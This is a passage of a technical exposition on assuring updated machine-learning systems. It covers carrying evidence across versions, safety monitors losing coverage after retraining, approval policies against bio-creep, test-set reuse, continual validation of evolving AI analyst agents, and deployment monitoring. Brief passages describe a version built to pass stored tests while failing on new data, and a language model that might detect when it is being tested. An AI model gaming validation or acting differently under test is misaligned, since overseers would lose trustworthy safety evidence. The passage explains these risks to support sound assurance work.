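To avoid the paradox, the assessor has to rule out the pairing of a superb A with an inadequate B. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues do this with a stronger belief that they call unconditional improvement. It states that B is no worse than A with probability $\varphi$ *whatever A's true failure probability is*. In symbols, for every range $I$ of possible values,

$$\Pr(x_B \le x_A \mid x_A \in I) = \varphi.$$

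The weak belief needs to hold only on average over all values of $x_A$, so the opponent can concentrate the 5% of doubt where A is perfect. Unconditional improvement spreads the doubt evenly over those values, so even if A turns out to be superb, B is still no worse with probability 95%. The assessor's confidence that the change was an improvement therefore stays the same, however long A's record of successes is.

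Whether an assessor may claim this depends on the reason for expecting improvement. Salako and colleagues describe several common cases.

| Change from A to B | Reason to expect B to be no worse | Does the reason apply whatever A's true failure probability? |
|---|---|---|
| A new product replaces A, built by better methods | Better methods usually leave fewer faults | No, because A may be an unusually good product of its kind |
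| Developers remove known defects from A | The failures those defects caused stop | Yes, unless the fix adds a new fault |
| Developers add an independent safety monitor to A | Every demand on which B fails unsafely is one on which A did too | Yes, unless the monitor itself does harm |
| A system moves from deliberately harsh tests to ordinary use | Use contains fewer of the demands that cause most failures | Yes, unless the testers misjudged which demands are hard |
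| An ordinary commercial product moves to a milder environment | Products of this type generally fail less there | No, because this product may be an exception |

When tests are harsher than use, the argument relies on the sum over kinds of demand from the first section. The failure rate on each kind stays the same and only the frequencies change, so moving from a test with many failure-prone demands to a use with fewer of them can only lower the overall failure rate. The same argument might justify the stronger belief about the car that moves from winter to summer, if someone could show that it fails more often in the adverse conditions.

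With unconditional improvement, confidence in B increases as A's record grows and then levels off. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues prove what it approaches as A's failure-free record becomes very long. If B has itself handled $n$ demands without a failure, the limit is

$$\text{confidence that } x_B \le p \;=\; \frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^n},$$

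where $\varepsilon$ is the engineering target and $p$ the required bound, as before.

In the proof, as A's successes accumulate, the probability moves towards the pairs in which A's failure rate is lowest. Even there, B must be no worse than A with probability $\varphi$, so the opponent can put only $1-\varphi$ on pairs in which B misses the bound. Within that limit, the opponent makes B as bad as the beliefs allow. The lowest failure rate the prior allows for A need be no lower than $\varepsilon$, and B's can equal it. This leaves two pairs, one with probability $\varphi$ in which both versions fail at the rate $\varepsilon$, and one with probability $1-\varphi$ in which A fails at the rate $\varepsilon$ and B at a rate just above $p$. B's own successes then raise the probability of the first pair relative to the second, as in the single-system calculation.

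The result is in fact the single-system formula with $\varphi$ in place of $\theta$, the assessor's confidence before testing that the version meets its target. For the safety monitor, with $\theta = 0.9$, $\varphi = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $p = 0.0001$, the old record makes this much difference:

| B's demands without failure | Confidence in B without A's record | Confidence in B with a very long failure-free record of A |
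|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 99.6% |

A's record is most valuable just after the change, when B has little operating history of its own. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) reached the same conclusion in a later study, *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, which also assumes some prior confidence that the design has no faults.

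The value of the old record is also capped. It can raise the odds that B meets its bound from 9 to 1 to at most 19 to 1, and about 8,300 successes of B's own would do the same. A million failure-free demands on A are therefore worth no more than about 8,300 on B. The assessor needs a better argument that B is an improvement on A to raise this cap. The old record could be worth up to 26,600 of B's own successes if $\varphi = 0.99$, but it adds nothing if $\varphi$ is no higher than $\theta$.

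The top row of the table implies that if a regulator asks for 95% confidence, a very long record of A would in theory let B into service without any operational testing, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out in a footnote. This is uncomfortable because the decision would then depend entirely on the 95% in $\varphi$, which is a judgement about the change and not an observation of B.

The theorem also requires the assessor to have the same prior confidence $\theta$ that each version meets the target, and the target must be stricter than the bound. Within each version, demands must be independent and the failure probability constant, so the result does not cover a version that keeps learning. The formula is only a limit, and the 2022 paper does not give an exact value for shorter records of A.

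The theorem applies only if neither version has failed, but a failure is often the reason for an update. If a car hits a cyclist and its maker corrects the fault, the theorem does not apply because the old version has failed. Salako and colleagues add that the failure may have exposed an error in the assumptions behind the original assessment. An assessor who starts again with the corrected version and the same assumptions may be too optimistic.

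### Where the confidence in improvement comes from

Salako and colleagues recommend basing $\varphi$ on how often similar changes have done harm in the past. Engineers use this argument informally, but in 2020 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on $\varphi$. On the uniform prior from the earlier section, a vendor whose last $k$ updates all did no harm can expect the next to do none with probability $(k+1)/(k+2)$. By this rough calculation, reaching 95% takes 18 harmless updates in a row. The vendor also has to know that they were harmless, which may take as much testing for each update as the method was meant to save.

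Retraining rarely resembles the favourable rows in the table of changes. A programmer who fixes a known defect can usually point to the lines that changed and the failures that should stop. But a vendor that retrains a classifier on newer scans changes millions of weights at once and cannot predict which errors will disappear or which new ones will appear. The hospital might reasonably expect the March model to be better on average, because newer data usually help, but this is close to the weak belief about products built by better methods. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that makers may change a car to improve its performance, which does not necessarily make it safer.

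Adding a safety monitor seems to provide a more secure basis for carrying evidence over. Suppose a car's controller is a neural network that nobody can fully verify, and engineers add a simple, separate monitor that brakes when a collision is imminent. If the monitor never causes an accident, the new car can crash only in situations where the old one would have crashed, so it is at least as safe, however good the controller is.

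It is easy to extend this argument too far. Once the monitor is in place, the maker keeps training the controller. Each new controller drives more safely than the last, and the monitor is the same one that engineers verified, so the car as a whole should keep getting safer. An assessor could then test the two parts separately and calculate

$$\text{crash rate of the car} = \text{crash rate of the controller alone} \times (1 - \text{coverage}),$$

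where coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevents. Estimating the two factors separately needs far less testing than counting the crashes that get past both. But the calculation is valid for a new controller only if the monitor's coverage stays the same, and coverage depends on which mistakes the controller makes.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to drive a car from sensor data, and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It used simulated LiDAR, which maps surroundings with laser light, to measure the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and it triggered emergency braking when the car came too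 close to one.

The 2,400 scenarios combined each of 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each trip started at a different point in a simulated town and went through 15 other locations. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers recorded its actions and replayed them with the monitor present. They recorded the monitor's alerts throughout the replay but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because unnecessary braking earlier might have changed the rest of the drive and kept the original hazard from arising. If the car then avoided the collision, they counted the crash as prevented. Coverage was the number of prevented crashes divided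 by the number the controller caused without the monitor.

Training made the controller safer overall, though not at every stage. In the lightest traffic, C1 crashed 0.95 times per kilometre and C5 crashed 0.29 times. The monitor helped every controller, but its coverage in that traffic fell from 76% with C1 to 57% with C5. Comparing C2 with C5 shows the effect of this drop.

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
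|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | C2 | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| | C5 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | C2 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| | C5 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 was safer than C2 when each drove alone, but crashed more often when each was paired with the monitor. The contrast was greatest with twice the vehicles, where C5 alone had 26% fewer crashes than C2 alone, but C5 with the monitor had 18% more than C2 with the monitor.

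An assessor who measured coverage with C2 and assumed that it still applied to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. The car with C2 averaged 0.154, so the assessor would also have predicted a lower crash rate with C5 than with C2, when it was actually higher.

A monitor's coverage can fall without the car becoming less safe. Suppose an old controller gets into 80 hazards that the monitor can handle and 20 that it cannot, so the car crashes 20 times and coverage is 80%. If training only removes 70 of the easy hazards, coverage drops to 33%, but the car still crashes 20 times. It becomes less safe only if the new controller also gets into more of the hard hazards, say 25 instead of 20. Without the monitor, the new controller would still look much better than the old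 one, with 35 crashes instead of 100. The retrained car may therefore crash in situations where the old car did not, whereas first adding the monitor introduced no new crashes.

The choice of baseline also matters. With the monitor, C5 was safer than C1, C3 and C4 at every level of traffic, and only C2 did better. A company that replaced C4 with C5 would have seen an improvement and had no reason to suspect that the earlier C2 worked better with its monitor.

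The experiment is small and artificial. Even at its best, the simulated car crashed every few kilometres, which made crashes easy to count but is far more often than a car ready for the road would crash. The researchers trained only one series of controllers, and another might show a different pattern. The paper gives no margins of error, and the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 in the lightest traffic could easily be chance. The set-up also prevented the monitor from causing accidents, for instance by braking so hard that another car hits the monitored car from behind. A real monitor can cause such accidents, and might do so more often if the controller learns bolder manoeuvres.

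Terrosi and colleagues present their result as a "proof of existence". It does not show how often better controllers make real cars less safe, but one clear example is enough to show that assessors need evidence before assuming that a better controller makes a car safer or that coverage stays constant. They conclude that makers need to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part, which takes much more work than assessing them separately. Zhao and colleagues had earlier noted that, for cars whose software evolves during road testing, an unchanging monitor might justify treating the accident rate as constant, but only as a first approximation, because the evolving controller changes which failures the monitor has to catch.

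### Miles driven by earlier versions

The same problem arises with real fleets, whose records are much larger. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, equipment change or expansion into a new area can weaken predictions based on past miles. Even if a fleet has so far caused less harm than human drivers, an update that introduces a major safety problem could end that advantage. Few makers would leave their software unchanged for the years it can take to show that a fleet causes fewer deaths.

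Two-version inference can use such miles without treating them as the new version's own, but the assessor needs to know which version drove them, and a fleet total such as Waymo's does not show this. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores the software version with every decision, along with the sensor data an analyst would need to judge the decision later. They accept that a maker may not always be able to keep such a log.

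Even with such a log, the method handles only one change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call their results a first step towards using experience gathered over many changes, possibly including some that nobody claims improve safety. Doubts about individual changes accumulate. If each of ten updates has a 95% chance of doing no harm, independently of the others, the chance that none does harm is only about 60%.

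## Approving a long series of updates

Even when every update is tested before release, the risk of having approved an unacceptable one can grow as updates accumulate. Suppose the vendor retrains the hospital's classifier every quarter, collects fresh labelled scans each time, and releases the new model only if it passes a statistical test. An unacceptable model would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Many people would accept that risk for a single update.

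Over a series of updates, the odds get worse. If every proposed update is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the first $G$ gets through is

$$1-(1-0.05)^G.$$

This chance exceeds one half after 14 updates, or three and a half years of quarterly releases, and reaches 64% after 20 updates and 92% after 50. The risk is smaller for a vendor whose updates are mostly good, but if one update in five is bad, the chance of releasing at least one bad update over 50 updates is still about 40%. A stricter test only delays the problem. If bad updates pass with probability 0.5%, the chance exceeds one half after 139 updates, which a team that edits an AI agent's prompts every working day reaches in about seven months.

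### Gradual decline

Quality can also decline without any statistical error. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of bleeds it finds, and its specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it clears. Improving one often slightly lowers the other, so a practical approval rule has to tolerate small losses. Suppose the rule lets an update lose one percentage point of sensitivity if it gains any specificity. A vendor's classifier starts with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and each of the next ten updates loses one point of sensitivity and gains a tenth of a point of specificity. Every update satisfies the rule, but the tenth has 85% sensitivity and 91% specificity, so the hospital misses three times as many bleeds as it did with the original classifier.

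Larger test sets make false approvals rarer but do not prevent this decline. They can even speed it up, because more data make it easier to show that a loss is within the permitted point. The same problem occurs in drug trials, where statisticians call it bio-creep. A trial may show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than the current one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, treatment can get steadily worse.

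Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied both problems in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting companies change medical software under a protocol agreed in advance. They looked for a fixed rule, called an approval policy, that would decide which proposed updates may be deployed and limit both problems.

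They began by defining when one version may replace another. Let $m_k(f)$ be the score of version $f$ on measure $k$, such as sensitivity, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the largest tolerable loss on that measure, known as the non-inferiority margin. Replacing $f$ with $f'$ is acceptable if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f)-\varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k \quad\text{and}\quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \text{ for at least one } k.$$

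Feng and colleagues draw an arrow from each version to every acceptable replacement and call the result an acceptability graph. With margins of zero, an update may not lose anything on any measure. Wider margins permit trade-offs, but they also allow a chain of acceptable updates to end in a version that is not an acceptable replacement for the first. Suppose both margins are 5 points and the first version has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A second version with 86% sensitivity and 91% specificity is an acceptable replacement for the first. A third with 88% sensitivity and 87% specificity is an acceptable replacement for the second, since it gains 2 points of sensitivity and loses 4 of specificity. But the third version is worse than the first on both measures.

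A policy therefore has to specify which earlier version each update must match. One simple policy in the paper, Baseline, compares every update with the first approved version. This prevents a gradual decline below the starting point, but it lets a company lose later improvements. Another, Reset, compares each update with the version now in use. This protects recent improvements but permits bio-creep.

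### Two error rates and two policies

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for at least one previously approved version. This definition covers both false approvals and bio-creep. Their first error rate, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent time window.

To control it, their first policy compares each proposed version with every approved one, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the new version fails. The policy has to divide the permitted error among updates, but not among the comparisons for a single update, because a bad version can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. Each update's tests use up part of the total permitted error, which is 0.2 in the simulations, and that part becomes available again once the tests fall outside the window. With an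 unlimited window, it would never become available again, and the policy would eventually be able to approve almost nothing.

The second error rate tolerates more bad approvals when there is more real progress. It relies on benchmarks, which are approved versions that have tested better than the previous benchmark with no margin for losses. The policy limits

$$\frac{\text{expected bad approvals in the window}}{\text{expected value of }(1+\text{new benchmarks in the window})}$$

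and a similar ratio for benchmarks that are not really better. Each new benchmark increases the budget for later tests. Dividing by the number of approvals instead would invite abuse, since a company could inflate it by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

Both policies test a version only on data that arrive after its developers propose it. A version that fails at first can be retested over several periods as more data arrive, and the policy spreads its permitted error across these tests.

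The simulations compared these policies with Baseline, Reset, a Blind policy that approves everything and a Fixed policy that keeps the first version. All margins were 5 points, and each scenario ran 50 times. In the first scenario, every proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so two steps made both measures worse. In the second, versions improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, developers retrained a model on a growing dataset. In the fourth, each proposed version was 4 points better than the one in use. The table shows sensitivity in each scenario, and specificity followed a similar pattern.

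| Policy | Steady decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | Growing dataset, average over time | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Blind | Not run | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Limits bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
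| Limits bad approval ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Reset lost about 7 points in the first scenario by approving about nine updates. Baseline did badly in the second, approving more than 40 updates because almost anything was acceptable compared with the weak first version. The two new policies avoided both failures but approved good updates more slowly, which lowered average sensitivity by about 2 points compared with Reset in the last two scenarios. Blind approval did best in those two scenarios, but only because the developers' proposals were good.

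The guarantee also lets bad approvals accumulate over time. A budget of 0.2 per window of 15 periods allows about two in 150 periods. Feng and colleagues concede that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing performance. They suggest that experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### When the population changes

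The proofs assume that patients and data sources stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when they change by making performance rise and fall over time, with every proposed version worse on average than the one in use. The first policy still made few mistakes when all versions rose and fell together and their ranking stayed the same. When the ranking changed over time, it approved some versions that only looked good at the time. Average sensitivity was then 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the version it should have kept.

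Keeping a version fixed is not safe either. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, therefore added a third option. The system may abstain at a fixed cost, for instance by passing a patient to a doctor. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from always abstaining to approving everything at once, and gives each a weight. After each period it multiplies the weight of strategy $j$ by

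$$e^{-\lambda L_j},$$

where $L_j$ is the strategy's average loss (a penalty for poor predictions or abstentions) and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With $\lambda = 1.6$, about the value in Feng's simulations, a strategy with a loss of 0.30 per period drops to about a twenty-fifth of its original weight relative to one with a loss of 0.10 within ten periods. The deployed system combines the versions that the strategies favour, in proportion to these weights.

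Feng proves that the average loss over the whole period stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin, provided there is a known limit on how much any version's loss can rise from recent periods to the next. No fixed strategy was best in all four simulated settings, but the method with 12 candidate strategies matched or beat the best of the four fixed strategies in each setting.

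Feng used ten years of intensive-care records to simulate a developer who retrained a model every quarter to predict hospital deaths. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method kept the average loss at about 0.08, and approving every update blindly did slightly better, at 0.075. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, a locked model's average error in predicting star ratings grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about a decade. Repeated testing against a fixed standard did best on these data, and Feng's method came close.

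An average can be acceptable even when one quarter is bad, so this guarantee would suit a hospital less well than a business that can offset one month's losses with another's gains. The hospital would also need correct labels for a new sample of scans in every period.

### Why one test set wears out

Fresh labelled data are expensive, especially in medicine, so developers are tempted to test every update on the same test set. This is safe if they choose all the updates before seeing any results, but not if the results influence what they try next.

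A developer can overfit a test set with very little information about it, as an extreme example shows. Suppose 1,000 programs toss coins to decide whether each of the same 1,000 test scans shows bleeding. For each program, the developer learns only whether it got more than half of the scans right. The developer reverses the answers of every program that did not, then combines all 1,000 programs by majority vote. The combined program will get about 79% of the test scans right, because each of its members agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance. It will still get only 50% right on any other scans, since the developer has learned nothing about how to detect bleeding.

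Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) gave an early answer, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A holdout is a test set that developers keep apart from their training data. In this method, developers can consult the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout.

1. The developer asks for a value, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
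3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it reports the training value. The developer learns only that the two are close.
4. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned quirks of the training data. The program then reports the holdout value with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
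5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

So most answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout, and the noise hides how much any single case contributes. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of the questions expose overfitting.

By their formula, however, the proof requires a holdout of about 51 million cases to answer 50 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, on a budget of ten. They chose some constants for simplicity, so a smaller holdout might be enough, but no hospital could come close to 51 million cases.

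In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues worked with FDA statisticians on a version for smaller test sets. Their procedure tells the developer only whether each update passed. As the coin-tossing programs show, even one bit per test can reveal too much, so the procedure also limits the overall error rate. Each proposal may depend on all the earlier results, so over 15 tests the developer could propose any of $2^{15}-1 = 32{,}767$ models. Dividing an overall error rate of 10% equally among them would leave each with about 0.0003%, and few good updates could pass such a strict test.

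The procedure recovers some of this lost ability in two ways. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. The procedure also accounts for how similar successive models are, since testing two nearly identical models carries little more risk than testing one. In the most effective variant, the developer states in advance exactly how the model would be updated if nobody looked at the results. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the easier it is for good ones to pass.

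The 2022 study tested this protection by simulating a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The first model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With an ordinary test for each change, at least one worse model passed in 75% of runs. The procedure then reported an AUC gain of at least 0.02 when the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected procedures limited approvals of worse models to 10% of runs.

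A second simulation, with 800 test cases, measured how many updates each procedure approved when most updates were good. Equal sharing approved an average of 2 out of up to 15 updates, and the best new procedure approved 5.5. Their final models had average AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The new procedures make a test set last longer, but the developer still has to decide in advance how many updates it will be used for, and the test cases get older with each update.

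### Continual validation

If a computer can generate new test cases with known answers, developers don't need to keep reusing an old set. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses generated cases in a method called continual validation, for AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The method limits the agent's false-positive rate (Type I error rate), which is how often it decides yes when the right answer is no.

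A single change can raise that rate far above its target. Sun and colleagues cite an agent with a target of 0.10 whose estimated rate on one benchmark rose from 0.082 to 0.780 when its developers replaced the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. Checking an agent's tools separately is not enough. In one case, two statistical tests each had a false-positive rate near 5%, but an agent that tried the second whenever the first gave a negative result had a rate of 5.87%.

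Continual validation therefore tests the complete agent. For each proposed update, the validator follows these steps.

1. Freeze the new version, memory included.
2. Choose a set of scenarios in which the right answer is no. One might have 36 volunteers, a tenth of whom drop out, and a drug just outside the permitted limits.
3. Simulate new datasets for every scenario, and run the frozen version on them.
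4. Count the false positives and calculate an upper confidence bound on the rate in each scenario.
5. Deploy the version only if every bound is below a threshold.

The datasets are created only after the version is frozen, so nobody can have tailored the version to them. The developer may study them afterwards, because the next update will be tested on new ones. A stored test set doesn't give this protection. A version could match a sound analysis on every stored dataset and return a positive result on all others, and it would pass despite a false-positive rate of 100% on new data.

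New data alone would not stop errors from accumulating over many updates, so the confidence required for approval has to rise. The validator starts with a lifetime risk $\delta$, the largest acceptable chance of *ever* deploying a version whose rate is above the threshold. It reserves a small part, $\delta_0$, for uncertainty about a standard analysis that serves as a reference. Update number $r$ receives the share

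$$\delta_r = \frac{6(\delta-\delta_0)}{\pi^2 r^2}.$$

The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so the shares add up to $\delta-\delta_0$ even over infinitely many updates. A bad version $r$ passes with probability at most $\delta_r$, and the chance that any bad version ever passes is at most the sum of these probabilities. With $\delta = 0.005$ and $\delta_0 = 0.001$, the first update has a share of about 0.0024 and the tenth about 0.000024. A rejected update also uses up its share, because otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting a bad version until it passed by luck.

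The validator does not have to divide $\delta_r$ among the scenarios, because a bad version exceeds the threshold in at least one scenario and can pass only if the bound for that scenario is misleadingly low.

The threshold has to be slightly stricter than the target rate $\alpha$ for individual decisions, because a bad version may have slipped through. If it has, the worst case is that the agent always says yes. Calling the threshold $\alpha'$, the chance of a false positive is then at most

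$$\alpha' + (1-\alpha')\delta.$$

Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives $\alpha' = (\alpha-\delta)/(1-\delta)$. For a target of 0.05 and a lifetime risk of 0.005, the threshold is 0.0452.

The shrinking shares add relatively few simulations, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta_r$. The validator needs far fewer if it also runs the reference analysis on the same datasets, because it then has to estimate only how many false positives the new version adds or removes. In one of the paper's settings, a version that adds no false positives needs 1,414 datasets per scenario as the first update and 4,050 as the thousandth. Without the reference, the first update would need about 28,000.

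Some updates need no new simulations. Suppose software restricts an agent to a fixed set of analyses, and the language model only chooses among them. The agent cannot return yes more often than a rule that returns yes whenever *any* of the analyses does. If that rule passes, the developer can change the prompt or replace the model without further testing. This also holds when a provider updates the model without notice, as long as the software around it stays the same.

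### Two experiments with evolving agents

Sun and colleagues tried the method on two agents. The first analysed bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active substance to the body as the original. The second analysed online experiments and decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. In each of ten rounds, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as developer and proposed one update to make the agent more useful. The researchers repeated the ten rounds 20 times for each of five deployment rules.

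The rules included continual validation, no validation, a fixed benchmark, a test that checked only whether the agent had become better at finding true positives, and Learn then Test, which evaluates a list of options once at the start. The table shows how many runs deployed a version with a false-positive rate above 5%. For rules under which no run did so, it also shows the final power (the chance of correctly saying yes) as a share of the power the same developer achieved when an oracle that knew the error rates chose the updates.

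| Deployment rule | Drug studies: runs above 5% | Drug studies: share of attainable power | Online experiments: runs above 5% | Online experiments: share of attainable power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | – | 12 of 20 | – |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | – | 19 of 20 | – |
| Fixed benchmark | 4 of 20 | – | 0 of 20 | 98% |
| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 52% | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 82% | 0 of 20 | 96% |

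Without validation, false-positive rates reached 0.098 in the drug studies and 0.183 in the online experiments. With continual validation, they stayed at or below 0.045 and 0.044, respectively. The improvement test was worse than no check in the online experiments, where the false-positive rate for one version reached 0.817. A rule that rewards an agent for more true positives can also reward it for more false positives.

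Learn then Test was safe but could not approve ideas missing from its original list, whereas continual validation could. Its rejections also sometimes led to better ideas. In one run, the developer proposed checking an online experiment every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 0.17. After the rejection, it proposed allowing an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusting the standard for the final day. That version passed with a false-positive rate of 0.043, but its power was only 0.21, so it would still miss about four in five useful features. An agent can therefore reach a high share of attainable power and still have low power.

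The fixed benchmark did slightly better than continual validation in the online experiments. All six updates that would have exceeded 5% happened to do so in scenarios that the benchmark covered. In the drug studies, the benchmark missed some harmful updates because they went wrong in scenarios it did not cover. Few developers can predict where updates will go wrong, so most need fresh simulations.

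Twenty runs without a bad deployment are also weak evidence for a lifetime risk of 0.5%. The calculation for failure-free trials shows, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 14%. The 0.5% figure therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

The most important of these is that the simulations represent real use, because the guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validator simulates. In the drug studies, Sun and colleagues checked the deployed versions in 690 other scenarios and found rates of at most 0.05 in at least 666 of them. The highest rate was 0.058, in scenarios where volunteers' responses to the drug affected who dropped out.

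A developer who knows the scenarios could do much more damage. If every simulated study has 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, a version could perform well at those sizes and return a positive result for every study of any other size. To counter this, the validator can draw extra scenarios at random after freezing the version. In a further experiment, this led the validator to reject twelve updates that raised the false-positive rate at other sizes, and the agent kept 79% of the attainable power. Random scenarios extend the guarantee to most of the range they are drawn from, but not beyond it.

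### Which claims can take this form

Continual validation needs only a valid upper bound on some risk, so it could in principle support claims about failures other than false positives. The failure must be clearly defined, and the validator must be able to produce as many new demands as needed, determine the right response to each, and show that they resemble real use. The system must also stay unchanged between updates and be unable to tell a test from a real demand. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume the last condition, which is plausible for a fixed statistical procedure but much less so for a language model that reasons about whether it is being tested.

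Statistical decisions suit the method unusually well, because whoever simulates a dataset sets the right answer. A car's safety monitor might suit it too, if engineers trust their driving simulator. Suppose they want to keep the monitor's probability of failure per demand below 1 in 10,000 through any number of updates, with a lifetime risk of 0.5% and no reference system. The first update would need about 58,000 simulated demands per scenario without a failure, and the hundredth about 150,000. A single claim at 95% confidence needs 30,000, so the lifetime guarantee is practical. For a limit of one failure in $10^9$ hours, the first update alone would need almost 6 billion simulated hours per scenario, and small errors in the simulator could easily matter more than such rare failures.

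Claims about good clinical judgement or availability fit poorly. People often disagree about the right clinical response, and availability depends on servers and networks that a simulation of the model leaves out.

The hospital's classifier falls in between. Whether a scan shows a bleed is usually clear, but nobody can yet assume that simulated scans are as varied and difficult as real ones. The vendor could keep the schedule of shrinking shares and use newly labelled real scans instead. If the classifier's true error rate is 1%, the vendor would need roughly 2,500 new scans for the first update and 5,000 for the twentieth to have a 90% chance of showing that the rate is below a 2% limit. A large hospital group might manage that with one update a quarter. The guarantee would cover only patients like those who supplied the scans, so the vendor would still have to find out whether next year's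 patients are like them.

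## Assessing a system while it is in use

As next year's patients arrive, a hospital can check whether they resemble this year's, which a vendor cannot know in advance. Monitoring collects evidence about the version in service, with its actual demands and users. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. They use a NIST report that divides monitoring into six kinds, covering function, operations, human use, security, compliance and large-scale effects. Checking whether patients have changed mainly concerns function.

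Monitoring cannot replace the assessment before release, because someone has to decide to start using a system before it has any record. It is also a poor way to learn about rare, severe failures. Suppose a car's emergency brake may fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and an update makes it fail on 1 in 1,000. Even a statistical alarm tuned to exactly this change, with a 2.5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, would typically need about 2,600 demands to detect it. By then the brake would have failed two or three times.

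### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The hospital can monitor the scans that go into the classifier, the answers that come out, or the outcomes, which are the answers checked against the truth.

Inputs can be checked as soon as they arrive, without labels. Software that compares this month's scans with the test scans could detect a new make of scanner on its first day. It would miss a new guideline on what counts as a bleed, because the guideline changes the right answers but not the scans.

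A change in the inputs may also be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it blurred digits, digits with a zigzag line across them, and digits moved off centre. They counted a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate as harmful. Only the off-centre digits consistently caused such a rise, although moving a digit is arguably the mildest of the distortions to a human eye. An alarm for any visible change would have gone off for all three distortions.

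Outputs are available just as quickly. They can show that a classifier has started giving every scan the same answer. If the hospital regularly reruns a fixed set of scans, they can also show that a vendor has changed the classifier without notice. Outputs are harder to interpret when the scans change too. If the classifier flags 12% of scans one month and 6% the next, either fewer patients had bleeds or the classifier is missing them.

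Only outcomes measure failures directly, and they require labels.

### Late, missing and altered labels

A hospital may learn of a missed bleed only when the patient returns weeks later. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, described below, accepts labels in delayed batches, but the wait for labels delays any alarm.

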